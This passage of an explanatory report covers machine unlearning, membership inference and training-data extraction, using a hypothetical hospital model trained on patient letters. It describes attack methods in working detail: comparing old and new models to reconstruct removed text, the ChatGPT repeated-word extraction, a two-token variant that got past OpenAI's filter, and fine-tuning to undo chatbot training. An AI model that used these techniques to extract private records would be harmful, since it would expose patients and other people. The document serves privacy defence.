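*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) defines the usual formal goal of unlearning as producing a model statistically close to one trained from scratch without the chosen data. The altered model may still predict a removed record well, because it learned from similar ones. If the company pushed the loss on one patient's appointment reminder far above the loss on other reminders, anyone who compared them could see that this reminder had been singled out.

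Exact methods reach this goal by retraining at least part of the model. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) describes the best known of these methods, SISA. The operator divides the training data into separate shards, trains a model on each shard and combines the models' answers. To remove a record, the operator retrains only the model that learned from it.

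With 20 shards of 2,000 letters each, removing one letter would take about a twentieth of the work of retraining everything. Removing one letter for each of 240 patients would save no work, because a random split would put about 12 of those letters in each shard and the company would have to retrain all 20 models. The company also has to divide the data before training, so it can't adopt this method after an attack without first retraining on everything.

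### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning methods adjust the existing weights instead of retraining the model from scratch. The simplest, gradient ascent, updates the weights to raise the model's loss on the chosen records, often while training normally on other records to preserve quality. This takes much less compute than retraining, but in recent tests researchers have often recovered the data that was meant to be removed.

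*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods of making a model forget some of the personal details it had been trained to memorise. The details were the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people. After one form of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but the method had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking. The researchers recovered up to 97% of the forgotten postcodes by choosing the *least* likely letter or digit at each position. They needed the model's scores for all the possible characters, which someone who had stolen the weights would have and an ordinary customer might not.

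Other methods teach the model to refuse questions about the removed data, and those refusals can reveal which data was removed. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) identified the forgotten entities with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten prompts, using only queries to the model and knowledge of the data it had kept. If the hospital model refused questions only about removed patients, a prober could use the refusals to list those patients.

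Unlearning can also fail when a company compresses the model to cut running costs. *DurableUn* (2026) reports that storing each weight in four bits can bring erased data back. However, Hu and colleagues recovered little private information this way. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes a method that left little verbatim memorisation after four-bit compression, with scores of 5.8 out of 100 on news and 0.9 on books. The risk therefore depends on the method and the data, so the company should test the compressed version it runs.

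The most demanding audit compares approximate unlearning with real retraining. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, require an altered model to meet three conditions at once:

- The AUC of a membership test on the removed records is between 0.45 and 0.55, close to guessing.
- The loss on removed records moves at least half as far as it does under real retraining, while the loss on kept records moves no more than a fifth of that distance.
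- Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, rises by no more than 10% on kept records and on new ones.

Suppose the removed letters have an average loss of 0.80 in the old hospital model and 1.60 in a model retrained without them. Unlearning must raise that loss to at least 1.20. The loss on the kept letters may fall by up to 0.16 but may rise by only about 0.095, because a larger rise would increase perplexity by more than 10%.

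Gulati and Wunder tried three approximate unlearning methods on a small Llama model fine-tuned on scientific text, and no configuration passed. Some models that had become much worse at predicting the kept text would have passed the membership test alone, because general damage also makes members harder to recognise. A model that really has forgotten the removed data can also fail the test. On a collection of books, a properly retrained model had an AUC of 0.257, apparently far from the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the AUC was 0.523 when the researchers compared the removed records with unused ones from the same pool. *PrivUn* (2026) found that Min-K, a common membership score, did not detect the removal of private emails.

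*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that after unlearning, a model's internal representations may differ from those of a retrained model even when its outputs look right. This matters most if someone obtains the weights. Gulati and Wunder don't claim that every approximate method fails, but their audit requires retraining the model for comparison, so a company that can afford the audit could release the retrained model instead.

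### Repeating the fine-tuning

The letters entered the hospital model only at fine-tuning, so the company can fine-tune the general model again without the removed letters. It must start from the general model's original weights, because further training of the current model would preserve some of those letters' influence. The company also has to replace anything it built from the old model, such as a smaller version trained on the old model's answers.

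Retraining the general model would take months and remove nothing, because that model was never trained on the letters. Retraining would make sense only if the sensitive data had been in the pretraining data. If a supplier owned the general model, the company would also have to wait for the supplier to retrain it.

Repeating the fine-tuning without the removed letters keeps them out of the new weights. It can still leave patients worse off, and testing the new model alone may not reveal this.

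### What a prober can learn by comparing versions

A prober who has outputs from both the old and new models can look for what changed. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned language models, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. Their attacker knows the start of a removed passage and tries to recover the rest by scoring each possible next word with

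log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new),

where p_old and p_new are the word's probabilities in the two models. The number w controls how strongly the score favours words that have become less likely. With w = 2, the formula ranks words by p_old² / p_new. Suppose a removed letter says "The scan showed metastases".

| Next word after "The scan showed" | Old model | New model | p_old² / p_new |
|---|---|---|---|
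| no | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| metastases | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.80 |

Both models give "no" a higher probability than "metastases", but comparing the two models yields "metastases". The attack is limited to words that the old model gave a reasonable probability, which keeps it from producing gibberish.

| Test | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
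| News, Llama-2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented patient notes | 0% | 14% | 21% |

Each percentage is the share of removed passages that the attack completed exactly. A company that tested only the new model on the patient notes would have found no leakage.

This attack needs detailed probabilities from the old model. Once the company retires that model, a prober without its weights can use only the outputs they saved, which may not cover every word they want to try. Membership inference needs much less from the old model. As with a partial rollback, if a letter's loss changes sharply between versions, say from 0.80 to 1.60, the company probably removed it. In the example of 600 people, the prober's first test missed 192 of the 240 members. Removing all 240 patients' letters could expose many of those 192.

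The letters that remain are at risk too. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that removing images from a classifier's training data usually changed its predictions less on the remaining training images than on images it had never seen. The classifier had memorised the remaining images, so its confidence on them was more stable. Fu and colleagues used the outputs of the models from before and after removal to sort images into removed, kept and never used, and were correct for 95.6% of images in one test with sharded training.

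Ordinary updates can leak information in the same way. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) explains this with averages. If a clinic's first ten patients have an average age of 60 and the average is 61 after ten more join, the new patients must average 2 × 61 − 60 = 62. A new patient is then hidden among ten people instead of 20. As more patients join, the latest average reveals less about any one of them, but the averages from before and after a patient joined still give the average age of that patient's group of ten.

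Michel and colleagues found a similar advantage against trained models when the attacker knew which update might contain the record. They tested adding records, not removing them, but for averages, at least, the subtraction works for both.

The company should therefore combine removals into a few releases and avoid running the old and new models side by side. Adding unrelated data to disguise the change is a poor defence. Wu and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed, and the attack's success fell only slightly. Fu and colleagues had more success against their own attack with label-only access, differential privacy, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout gave the best balance of privacy and accuracy.

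### Why removing some letters can expose others

Removing only the letters that are easiest to identify might be an efficient compromise. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tried this with an image classifier in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They ranked 50,000 training images by how easily a membership test could identify them, removed the top 5,000 and trained again.

Before the removal, the likelihood-ratio test found 1.5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. It found only 0.1% among the 45,000 less exposed images, so the researchers expected about that rate after retraining. The actual rate was 0.6%, less than half the original rate but higher than expected, because images that had seemed safe were now exposed.

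The researchers ruled out random variation, the smaller dataset and duplicate images as explanations. The most likely cause is that some records make others harder to detect. If two letters describe the same very rare tumour, the model can learn the unusual wording from either. Once the company removes one, the model's ability to predict the other depends much more on having trained on it. For one image, removing ten carefully chosen neighbours raised the membership test's accuracy from 66% to 81%. Someone who could request the deletion of several records might use this to expose another person.

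*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in language models. The researchers added email addresses to a collection of articles, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on it and sent the model 25,000 prompts. They removed every address the model produced, then repeated the fine-tuning. The new model produced other addresses, and they needed four rounds of removal before no more appeared. Models retrained without any removals exposed fewer new addresses, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the result.

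Replacing the removed letters with new ones could lead the model to reproduce more of the letters that remain. When Borkar and colleagues added new addresses to the training data, the model produced more of the existing addresses in 41 of 45 comparisons.

If the company retrains in the same way, most of the remaining letters will be about as exposed as before. When Carlini and colleagues removed 5,000 random images instead of the most exposed ones, the membership test worked almost exactly as well on the rest. Borkar and colleagues found that removing random addresses could still expose new ones. Both results can hold because the average risk can stay the same while different people become the most exposed.

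Fu and colleagues found that even the average recognition rate rose. After they retrained a model without some of the images in one collection, a simple attack recognised 90.9% of the remaining members, up from 80.3%. That figure doesn't account for false positives, so the attack may have just labelled more images as members, whether or not they were.

### Training with differential privacy

To protect the remaining letters, the company has to change how it trains. Differential privacy is the only method discussed here with a mathematical limit on membership inference that holds for any attack. The usual way to apply it changes each training step:

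1. Calculate the adjustment to the weights that each letter would produce by itself.
2. Shrink any adjustment larger than a fixed limit.
3. Average the adjustments and add random noise.
4. Apply the noisy result to the model.

With a limit of 1, an adjustment of 0.6 from a routine letter stays the same, while an adjustment of 8 from a letter about a rare tumour shrinks to 1. Added noise then makes it hard to tell whether any one letter contributed.

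The strength of the guarantee depends on ε and on δ, a small allowance for cases in which the main limit doesn't hold. For any membership test,

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

This follows from a standard result that Michel and colleagues extend to sequences of models. The table leaves out δ, which should be tiny. Its last column shows how certain a prober could become about someone who started with a 40% chance of membership, like the people in the larger example.

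| ε | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives | Highest final chance of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 64% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 83% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 97% |
| 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit | Above 99.9% |

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula's upper limit on the true positive rate is above 100%. Brännvall and colleagues note that developers of large models often choose a loose limit to preserve quality, and that actual leakage can be well below it. With such a loose limit, the company would be relying on its tests, because the guarantee would rule out very little.

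The company also has to decide what counts as one record. If ε = 1 applies to each letter, a patient with three letters has a combined ε of 3, which raises the limit on an attacker's true positive rate from 2.7% to about 20% at 1% false positives. The guarantee should therefore cover all of a patient's letters together.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what the old model revealed. For a letter that stays in the training data, the new model can multiply the prober's odds by at most e^ε, apart from δ, on top of whatever the old answers revealed. For a removed letter, the prober can still compare the old model with the new one. Wu and colleagues found that adding noise to training largely cancelled the benefit of this comparison only when the noise was heavy. At that noise level, the new model was barely better on the kept data than the general model they had started from.

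Google's VaultGemma shows roughly how much quality a model loses when a developer uses differential privacy from the start of pretraining. Google released the one-billion-weight model in September 2025 with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google detected no memorisation in its tests, but judged the model about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Newer methods may have narrowed the gap.

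Fine-tuning could reduce quality less, because the general model has already learned to write without the letters. Drafts about rare cancers are most likely to get worse, since the noise can obscure anything that appears in only a few letters. The company should measure that loss separately, because an average over all drafts could hide it.

### Withdrawal and orders to delete a model

Withdrawing a model stops new queries immediately, provided nobody else has the weights. Brännvall and colleagues stress that an operator can withdraw a query service but can't recall weights it has shared. Withdrawal is a last resort for a model that keeps disclosing patients' details, and a weak membership score alone would hardly justify it.

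Companies sometimes have no choice because a regulator requires them to delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission has required several companies to delete models along with the data used to build them, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021, it ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models built from users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built from data one of its apps had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete models built from images of its customers.

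In all three cases, the Commission accused the company of collecting or using data improperly. None of the orders resulted from an outsider probing a model. On these precedents, successful probing of the hospital model would not be enough to require its deletion. The risk of a deletion order would be much greater if the investigation found that the clinics had no right to share the letters. The company should then ask the regulator before destroying the sealed copy it kept as evidence.

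### When to retrain

The decision depends on where the data entered, whether the company may use it and how many people a new model would protect.

| Finding | Main remedy | Is retraining warranted? |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator orders deletion, or the company had no right to use the letters | Withdraw and delete the model and anything built from it | Only with data the company may use |
| The model quotes identifiable letters | Filter immediately, or withdraw the model if that fails | Yes |
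| Tests can identify many members, and membership is sensitive | Repeat the fine-tuning with better protection for every letter | Yes |
| A few patients ask for deletion | Remove their letters from the dataset now and from the model in the next planned release | Yes, but in batches if the law allows the delay |
| Strong tests find no meaningful exposure | Keep the model and test again when better attacks appear | No |
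| The prober read a document in a store | Correct the permissions | No |
| An attacker copied the model's drafting skill | Restrict the accounts involved | No |
| A thief has the weights | Treat the letters in that copy as permanently at risk | Only to protect future versions |

Brännvall and colleagues leave open the legal question of whether unlearning or a later retraining satisfies a patient's right to erasure. The company should take legal advice before making a patient wait for the next release.

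In the hospital case, suppose a membership test identifies 20% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. If someone tested all 40,000 letters, it would identify about 8,000. Removing one letter for each of the 240 probed patients and retraining in the same way would reduce that number by about 48, and would give the original prober a second model to compare with the first. Retraining with ε = 1 for each letter would limit the number identified to about 1,090, even if the company removed nothing.

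The company should filter answers and stop returning word probabilities within days. It should then repeat the fine-tuning from the general model with differential privacy, rather than retrain merely to remove the 240 letters. The same release can leave out the letters of any patients who have asked for deletion. If the drafts become too poor to use, the company could try a looser privacy limit and low-rank fine-tuning, and rely more heavily on testing. If the tests still identify many patients, the remaining choice is to withdraw the model.

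### Checks before releasing a new model

Brännvall and colleagues treat a retrained model as a new release that needs its own assessment. The company should test the exact version it plans to run, with any compression applied, and keep the training data until testing is finished.

1. **Check what went in.** Confirm that training started from the general model and that no copies of removed letters remain under another file name.
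2. **Repeat the exposure test.** Use the same members and comparable non-members as in the investigation, and report results for the most exposed letters as well as the average.
3. **Look for newly exposed patients.** Compare each remaining letter's score in the old and new models, especially for rare cancers.
4. **Attack both models together.** Give the tester the old outputs a prober could have saved, and see whether the removed letters stand out.
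5. **Test extraction separately.** Liu and colleagues showed that a low membership risk doesn't limit how readily a model produces its training text.
6. **Audit the privacy guarantee.** If a test finds 20% of members at 1% false positives, ε must be at least ln(20), or about 3, apart from sampling error and δ. A claim of ε = 1 would then point to a mistake in the training software.
7. **Check clinical quality.** Have clinicians compare drafts from both models without knowing which is which.

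The company should also record the smallest leak its tests could detect. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. Among 1,000 training letters, such a test would flag about one by chance, and a few more flags would be hard to distinguish from chance. If three in every 1,000 letters were exposed, the company could miss all 120 exposed letters among the 40,000.

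The company should set the pass marks before seeing any results and have someone outside the product team decide whether the new model meets them. If the new model exposes the remaining patients as much as the old one did, the company shouldn't release it, because a release would give probers another version to compare without making anyone safer.

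## Changing access rules, terms and data policy

A retrained hospital model would soon face the same prober if the company still returned word probabilities to anyone with a login. Changing policy is the better response when the weakness lies in what the interface returns, who may use it, or what data goes into training. It can also be much faster than retraining, since the company can switch off probabilities in an afternoon. However, new access rules don't remove the letters' influence from the current weights, and new data rules protect only future models.

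The clearest public example is OpenAI's response in 2023, after researchers extracted some of ChatGPT's training data.

### The extraction of ChatGPT's training data

In July 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities noticed that ChatGPT responded oddly to one kind of repetitive request. It followed the request for a while, then produced unrelated text, some of it copied word for word from its training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 unique passages (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 passages for the same $200, or less than a cent each.

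OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers merged four public collections of web text and searched them for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. This method misses many matches, as the researchers found nearly twice as many when they checked 494 outputs by hand with a search engine. In the 2023 version, 16.9% of the outputs they tested for personal details contained memorised ones, such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays.

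Standard tests had suggested that the model was unlikely to leak memorised text, because its chatbot training had hidden that text without removing it. When the researchers prompted the model with random snippets of Wikipedia, only 0.02% of its output matched the web collections, compared with at least 0.85% for a similar OpenAI model without the chatbot training.

The team's summary, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, gives the first four dates below. The last three come from *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), an account by two security engineers at Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products.

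| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July 2023 | A researcher notices the odd behaviour |
| 31 July 2023 | The team finds the output in a public dataset |
| 30 August 2023 | The team sends OpenAI a draft of the paper |
| 28 November 2023 | The team publishes, after giving OpenAI 90 days |
| December 2023 | News sites report that ChatGPT now warns users who make such requests |
| 24 January 2024 | Dropbox tells OpenAI that a variation still works |
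| 29 January 2024 | Dropbox finds that OpenAI's filter now blocks the variation |
| 19 March 2024 | Dropbox publishes, with OpenAI's permission, before its 90 days are up |

### What OpenAI fixed and what it left in the model

OpenAI began to block requests that contained one token repeated many times. It also seemed to apply its terms of use, as 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service* reported that ChatGPT flagged a request to repeat a word forever as a violation. According to Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation*, the terms did not mention such requests and prohibited only "automated or programmatic" extraction of data, which does not obviously cover one person typing one request. CPO Magazine noted that OpenAI had made no public statement, which left the extent of the fix unclear.

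In The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a reporter could still make the attack work on a version of the model that Microsoft hosted on its Azure cloud. Mondaq's *ChatGPT leaking data*, a legal commentary, describes reproducing the leak in some cases in December. Breitenbach and Wood then found that the filter checked only for single repeated tokens. Repeating a two-token sequence got past it and produced memorised text from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI confirmed the finding and widened the filter within five days of the report.

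The team's summary distinguishes an exploit, a particular way of attacking a system, from the vulnerability that makes the attack possible. OpenAI's filter on requests stopped two exploits but did not fix the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorised text and could be pushed into producing it.

Nasr and colleagues confirmed this another way, using the fine-tuning service OpenAI offered its customers. For $3, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 passages they had already extracted, which undid much of the chatbot training. Given short snippets of Wikipedia, the altered model produced memorised text in 23.7% of its answers, up from 0.3%, and the new passages were not in the fine-tuning data. The rate for GPT-4 rose from 1.0% to 20.5%. The researchers think this attack is harder to prevent without significant changes to the fine-tuning service.

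OpenAI has since replaced these models, so the figures don't describe its current products. But they suggest that the hospital company should not let customers fine-tune a model trained on patients' letters until an auditor has tried to extract letters from a fine-tuned copy.

### What commercial interfaces return

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues compared what five commercial interfaces return and whether users can adjust the decoding settings.

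| Interface | Probabilities returned | User can adjust decoding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | None | No |
| Anthropic Claude | None | Yes |
| Azure OpenAI | 5 likeliest tokens | Yes |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | 20 likeliest tokens | Yes |
| Google Gemini | 20 likeliest tokens | Yes |

The table is a rough guide, because the rules vary within each company. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that support for settings can differ by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support probabilities, though the user still got some from GPT-5.1. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin reports an error when requesting probabilities from Gemini through an interface designed to imitate OpenAI's.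 A reply confirms that this interface did not yet support them. A company that builds on someone else's model should therefore test the exact model and interface it uses.

### Limiting probabilities and decoding controls

Rounding probabilities is a weak defence for long texts. If the hospital company rounds each one to two decimal places, a probability near 0.80 changes by at most 0.005, which changes the word's loss by about 0.006. Over a 500-word letter, errors in both directions mostly cancel out, so the average loss barely changes. Rounding hides more about unlikely words, because a probability of 0.004 becomes zero. Withholding probabilities is simpler and prevents an attacker from computing the loss directly.

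Decoding controls matter more for data extraction. Many services let users restrict the model's choice to the k likeliest tokens and raise the temperature, which makes the remaining choices more equally likely. If the correct next token ranks third, a user could limit the choice to three and give it a probability of nearly one third, however unlikely it was before. Liu and colleagues use this to set an upper limit on the chance of extracting a passage in one attempt:

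1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/rₗ,

where r is the rank of each correct token and l is the length of the passage.

Suppose a phrase from a patient's letter has five tokens with normal probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.02, 0.90 and 0.20, ranked first, first, third, first and second. The model would normally produce the phrase 0.26% of the time. A prober with full control of decoding could raise this to at most 1 × 1 × 1/3 × 1 × 1/2, or about 17%. A real prober would do worse, because reaching that limit requires knowing the rank of every correct token and changing the settings at each step. But clinicians don't need to change these settings to draft letters, so the company loses little by locking them.

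Liu and colleagues used passages from books to measure the combined effect of several defences on an open model. They counted a passage as extractable if a worst-case attacker would need no more than 2³² (about 4.3 billion) attempts. By this very cautious standard, 20% of passages were extractable from the original model. Further training to follow instructions and avoid verbatim copying reduced this to 0.4%, and limits on the interface reduced it to 0.03%.

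The extra training cut the risk by a factor of 50, and the interface limits then cut the remaining risk by a factor of about 13. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that the training could help less if customers can fine-tune the model.

### Why label-only access still leaks

Label-only access makes probing harder. OSLO, for example, requires substitute models trained on similar data. But the attack on ChatGPT used only the model's text output, and a prober can also infer membership from text.

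Kulkarni and colleagues tested a service that answers questions about a document the user supplies. To help the model, the service adds the most similar example from a private store to each prompt. The attack works like this:

1. The prober picks a document and a question whose answer they already know.
2. They send the question with only the first few words of the document, then repeat it with slightly more each time.
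3. They compare each answer with the correct one, giving the most weight to the earliest answers.

If the document is in the store, the service can retrieve all of it and answer correctly before the prober has supplied the relevant part. If it isn't, the service will usually get the early answers wrong or say that information is missing.

For one of the two models in the main tests, this method found 26.5% of member news articles at a 1% false positive rate. A test using the model's internal scores found 26.6%, so withholding those scores would have made almost no difference. The prober had only a paraphrase of each article, much as an outsider would have only a reconstruction of a clinic letter.

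One defence is to prompt the model several times with different examples, collect the most common words from its answers and have it write a final answer from those words. Only one of the prompts can contain the target document, so that document has less influence on the final answer. In most cases this reduced the attack's true positive rate at low false positive rates, by up to a factor of five. However, the service has to run the model several times for each question.

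### Quotas, identity checks and minimum output length

Like short-term throttling, quotas mainly slow down probers who have many documents to test. Kulkarni and colleagues' method found 19.7% of members when it used only the first tenth of each article, which takes about 50 queries for a 500-word text. At 80 queries a day, one account could test one such text in a day but would need 17 years to test 10,000. With 100 accounts, testing all 10,000 would take about two months.

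Identity checks make those 100 accounts harder to get. The hospital company sells only to hospitals, so it can require each hospital to confirm that every user works there. This wouldn't stop a curious employee or someone with a stolen login. Charging for queries is a poor substitute, since the attack on ChatGPT cost only $200. A brief search found no measurements of how much quotas or identity checks reduce membership probing.

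Kulkarni and colleagues also suggest preventing users from limiting answers to a single token, because word-by-word predictions can carry the strongest signals. They did not measure the effect of this rule separately, and it looks easy to evade, since a prober can read the first word of a longer answer and ignore the rest. They also suggest having users submit the document and the question separately and letting the service combine them. This is more promising because it prevents a prober from making the model continue the document itself. One of their attacks became less successful when it used only the answers.

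### Rules on training data

Access rules can fail, so the company should also reduce what a successful prober could find. It should first decide whose letters to use. A patient who agreed to let a clinic write to their doctor has not necessarily agreed to let a company train a product on the letter. If the company relies on consent, the form should explain that an outsider might work out that the patient's letter was used in training. Asking for consent lets people refuse before training, when leaving out their letters takes almost no work, but it doesn't make the model leak less.

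Deduplication (removing repeated text) is often recommended because models tend to memorise text that appears often in their training data. The evidence for it is less clear than this reasoning suggests. Nasr and colleagues tested two sizes of the open model Pythia, comparing the ordinary version of each with one trained on deduplicated data.

| Model | Share of output memorised, ordinary data | Share memorised, deduplicated data |
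|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion weights | 0.453% | 0.578% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 0.548% | 0.596% |

The deduplicated models produced slightly more memorised text. This may be because, if duplicates are removed but the amount of training stays the same, the model trains on each remaining document more often.

Liu and colleagues also found that repetitive boilerplate and highly unusual passages were especially easy to extract. Removing near-duplicates aggressively could therefore increase the worst-case risk by making the remaining text more distinctive. The hospital company should still remove exact copies, so that a letter filed five times counts only once, but it should test the result and avoid adding training passes to compensate for the smaller dataset.

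Removing names, dates of birth and patient numbers before training prevents the model from learning them from the letters. Simple pattern-matching isn't enough to find all personal details. Nasr and colleagues also used a language model, partly because some people write their email addresses in unusual ways. Even if all these identifiers are removed, a colleague could still reconstruct a letter from the patient's age, job and time off work, and test whether it was in the training data.

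Retention rules need to cover models as well as files. Suppose the company promises to delete letters after two years and trains a model on a letter 18 months old. Six months later it deletes the file, but the model may stay in use for years. The company should either retire each model by the earliest deletion date in its training data or leave letters close to their deletion dates out of training.

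Often the safest rule is to keep sensitive records out of the model's weights. The company could fine-tune the model on invented letters to teach it the format, and let it look up real letters in a store that checks permissions. If a clinician is allowed to open the letters of 300 patients, the system should search only those letters, so that the clinician can probe only records they can already read. A system that searches all 40,000 letters and checks permissions afterwards could still reveal through its answers that a forbidden letter exists.

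A store also lets the company delete a letter without retraining the model. However, the model may learn less about unusual cases from invented letters, and mistakes in the permissions would expose whole documents. These drawbacks are probably acceptable for the hospital model, since staff can correct a permission in minutes.

### Terms that forbid probing

If the terms ban probing, the company has a clear reason to suspend an abuser without proving that anyone was harmed. The ban can also support a legal claim, and honest customers can see where the limits are, but it won't deter someone planning blackmail with a stolen login.

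Researchers and rights holders have more to lose. A university's lawyers may refuse to approve a study that breaks a contract, and an author who tests whether a model can reproduce a novel could lose the account needed to collect evidence. Outsiders sometimes find problems that operators miss. According to a summary by Nasr and colleagues, ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users, and as far as they knew, nobody had noticed how readily it produced training data. They also used a fine-tuned GPT-4 to reconstruct parts of several *New York Times* articles, which is the kind of evidence a publisher would want.

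The ChatGPT case doesn't show how often terms deter people. Dropbox's engineers kept testing after the warnings appeared, but they worked for a large OpenAI customer, and a graduate student might have stopped. OpenAI also supported some of this research, giving Nasr and colleagues free credits and access to GPT-4 fine-tuning. That support depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and a researcher who read only the terms would not have known to expect it.

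A better rule would prohibit probing based on its purpose and allow authorised tests. The hospital company could forbid users from trying to find out whether another person's letter was in the training data, or to recover that letter, except under a published research policy. It should not forbid repeated queries or requests for short answers, which clinicians often make. Patients who want to know whether the company used their own letters shouldn't have to probe the model. The company can confirm their identity, check its manifest and tell them.

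### Safe harbours and disclosure

A safe harbour is a written promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow stated rules. A brief search found no current policy that makes clear whether it covers membership probing, so the two reports to OpenAI are the best evidence here of how disclosure works. In both cases, the researchers reported privately and the expected delay before publication was 90 days. Dropbox published after 55 days, once OpenAI had changed its filter and agreed to publication.

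Ninety days is too long to leave patients exposed. The hospital company could ask researchers to wait that long before publishing details, while committing itself to restrict access within a day or two of confirming a leak. Its safe harbour might include these terms:

- Researchers register the accounts they will use and stay within an agreed number of queries.
- They test invented letters or their own records, and stop if the model reveals anything about another patient.
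- They report a leak within three days, and delete any patient data once the company has a secure copy.
- The company replies within five working days, does not suspend or sue anyone who followed the rules, and allows publication after 90 days even if it hasn't fixed the problem.

Researchers who may test only invented letters can't measure membership inference unless some of those letters were in the training data. The company can plant some invented letters, called canaries, before training and give researchers a list that mixes them with unused ones. The researchers submit their guesses about which letters were planted, and the company then reveals the answers.

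The promise binds only the company, so a hospital, a cloud host or a patient could still object, and a prosecutor could still bring charges. The company should state this in the policy and ask its cloud host to agree to the same rules.

### Testing, dating and reviewing a change

Before changing a rule, the company should run its membership and extraction tests through the existing interface. After the change, it should repeat them with the same letters, so that any difference comes from the rule. It should then give an auditor a few days to try to get around the change. OpenAI's first filter blocked the published attack but missed a close variation, which an auditor might have found.

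The tests must cover every way to access the model, including the website, the programming interface, copies on other companies' clouds, older versions and fine-tuned copies. The team that attacked ChatGPT recommends testing the underlying model as well as the finished chatbot, because chatbot training can hide what the model has memorised. The company should also count the legitimate requests that the new rule blocks. For example, if withholding probabilities disables software that highlights doubtful words, clinicians may miss mistakes in their drafts.

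The hospital company should date each change. If someone later discovers probing from 20 January, investigators will need to know whether the service still returned probabilities that day. OpenAI publishes a dated log of changes to its API that lists the models affected. The company should publish a similar log and keep a fuller private version with test results.

A public entry might read:

> From 1 February, the service no longer returns word probabilities, because our tests showed that they could help someone identify patients whose letters we used in training. Hospitals that need the probabilities for safety checks can apply for a 90-day exemption, which covers named accounts only. We will review this rule by 1 May, or sooner if we release a new model or learn of a new attack.

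The company should review the exemptions that let some hospitals keep receiving probabilities, rather than renew them automatically. Otherwise, a prober with access to an exempt account can keep using probabilities long after everyone else has lost them. At each review, the company should close any exemption that a hospital has stopped using and repeat the membership tests through the remaining exempt accounts.
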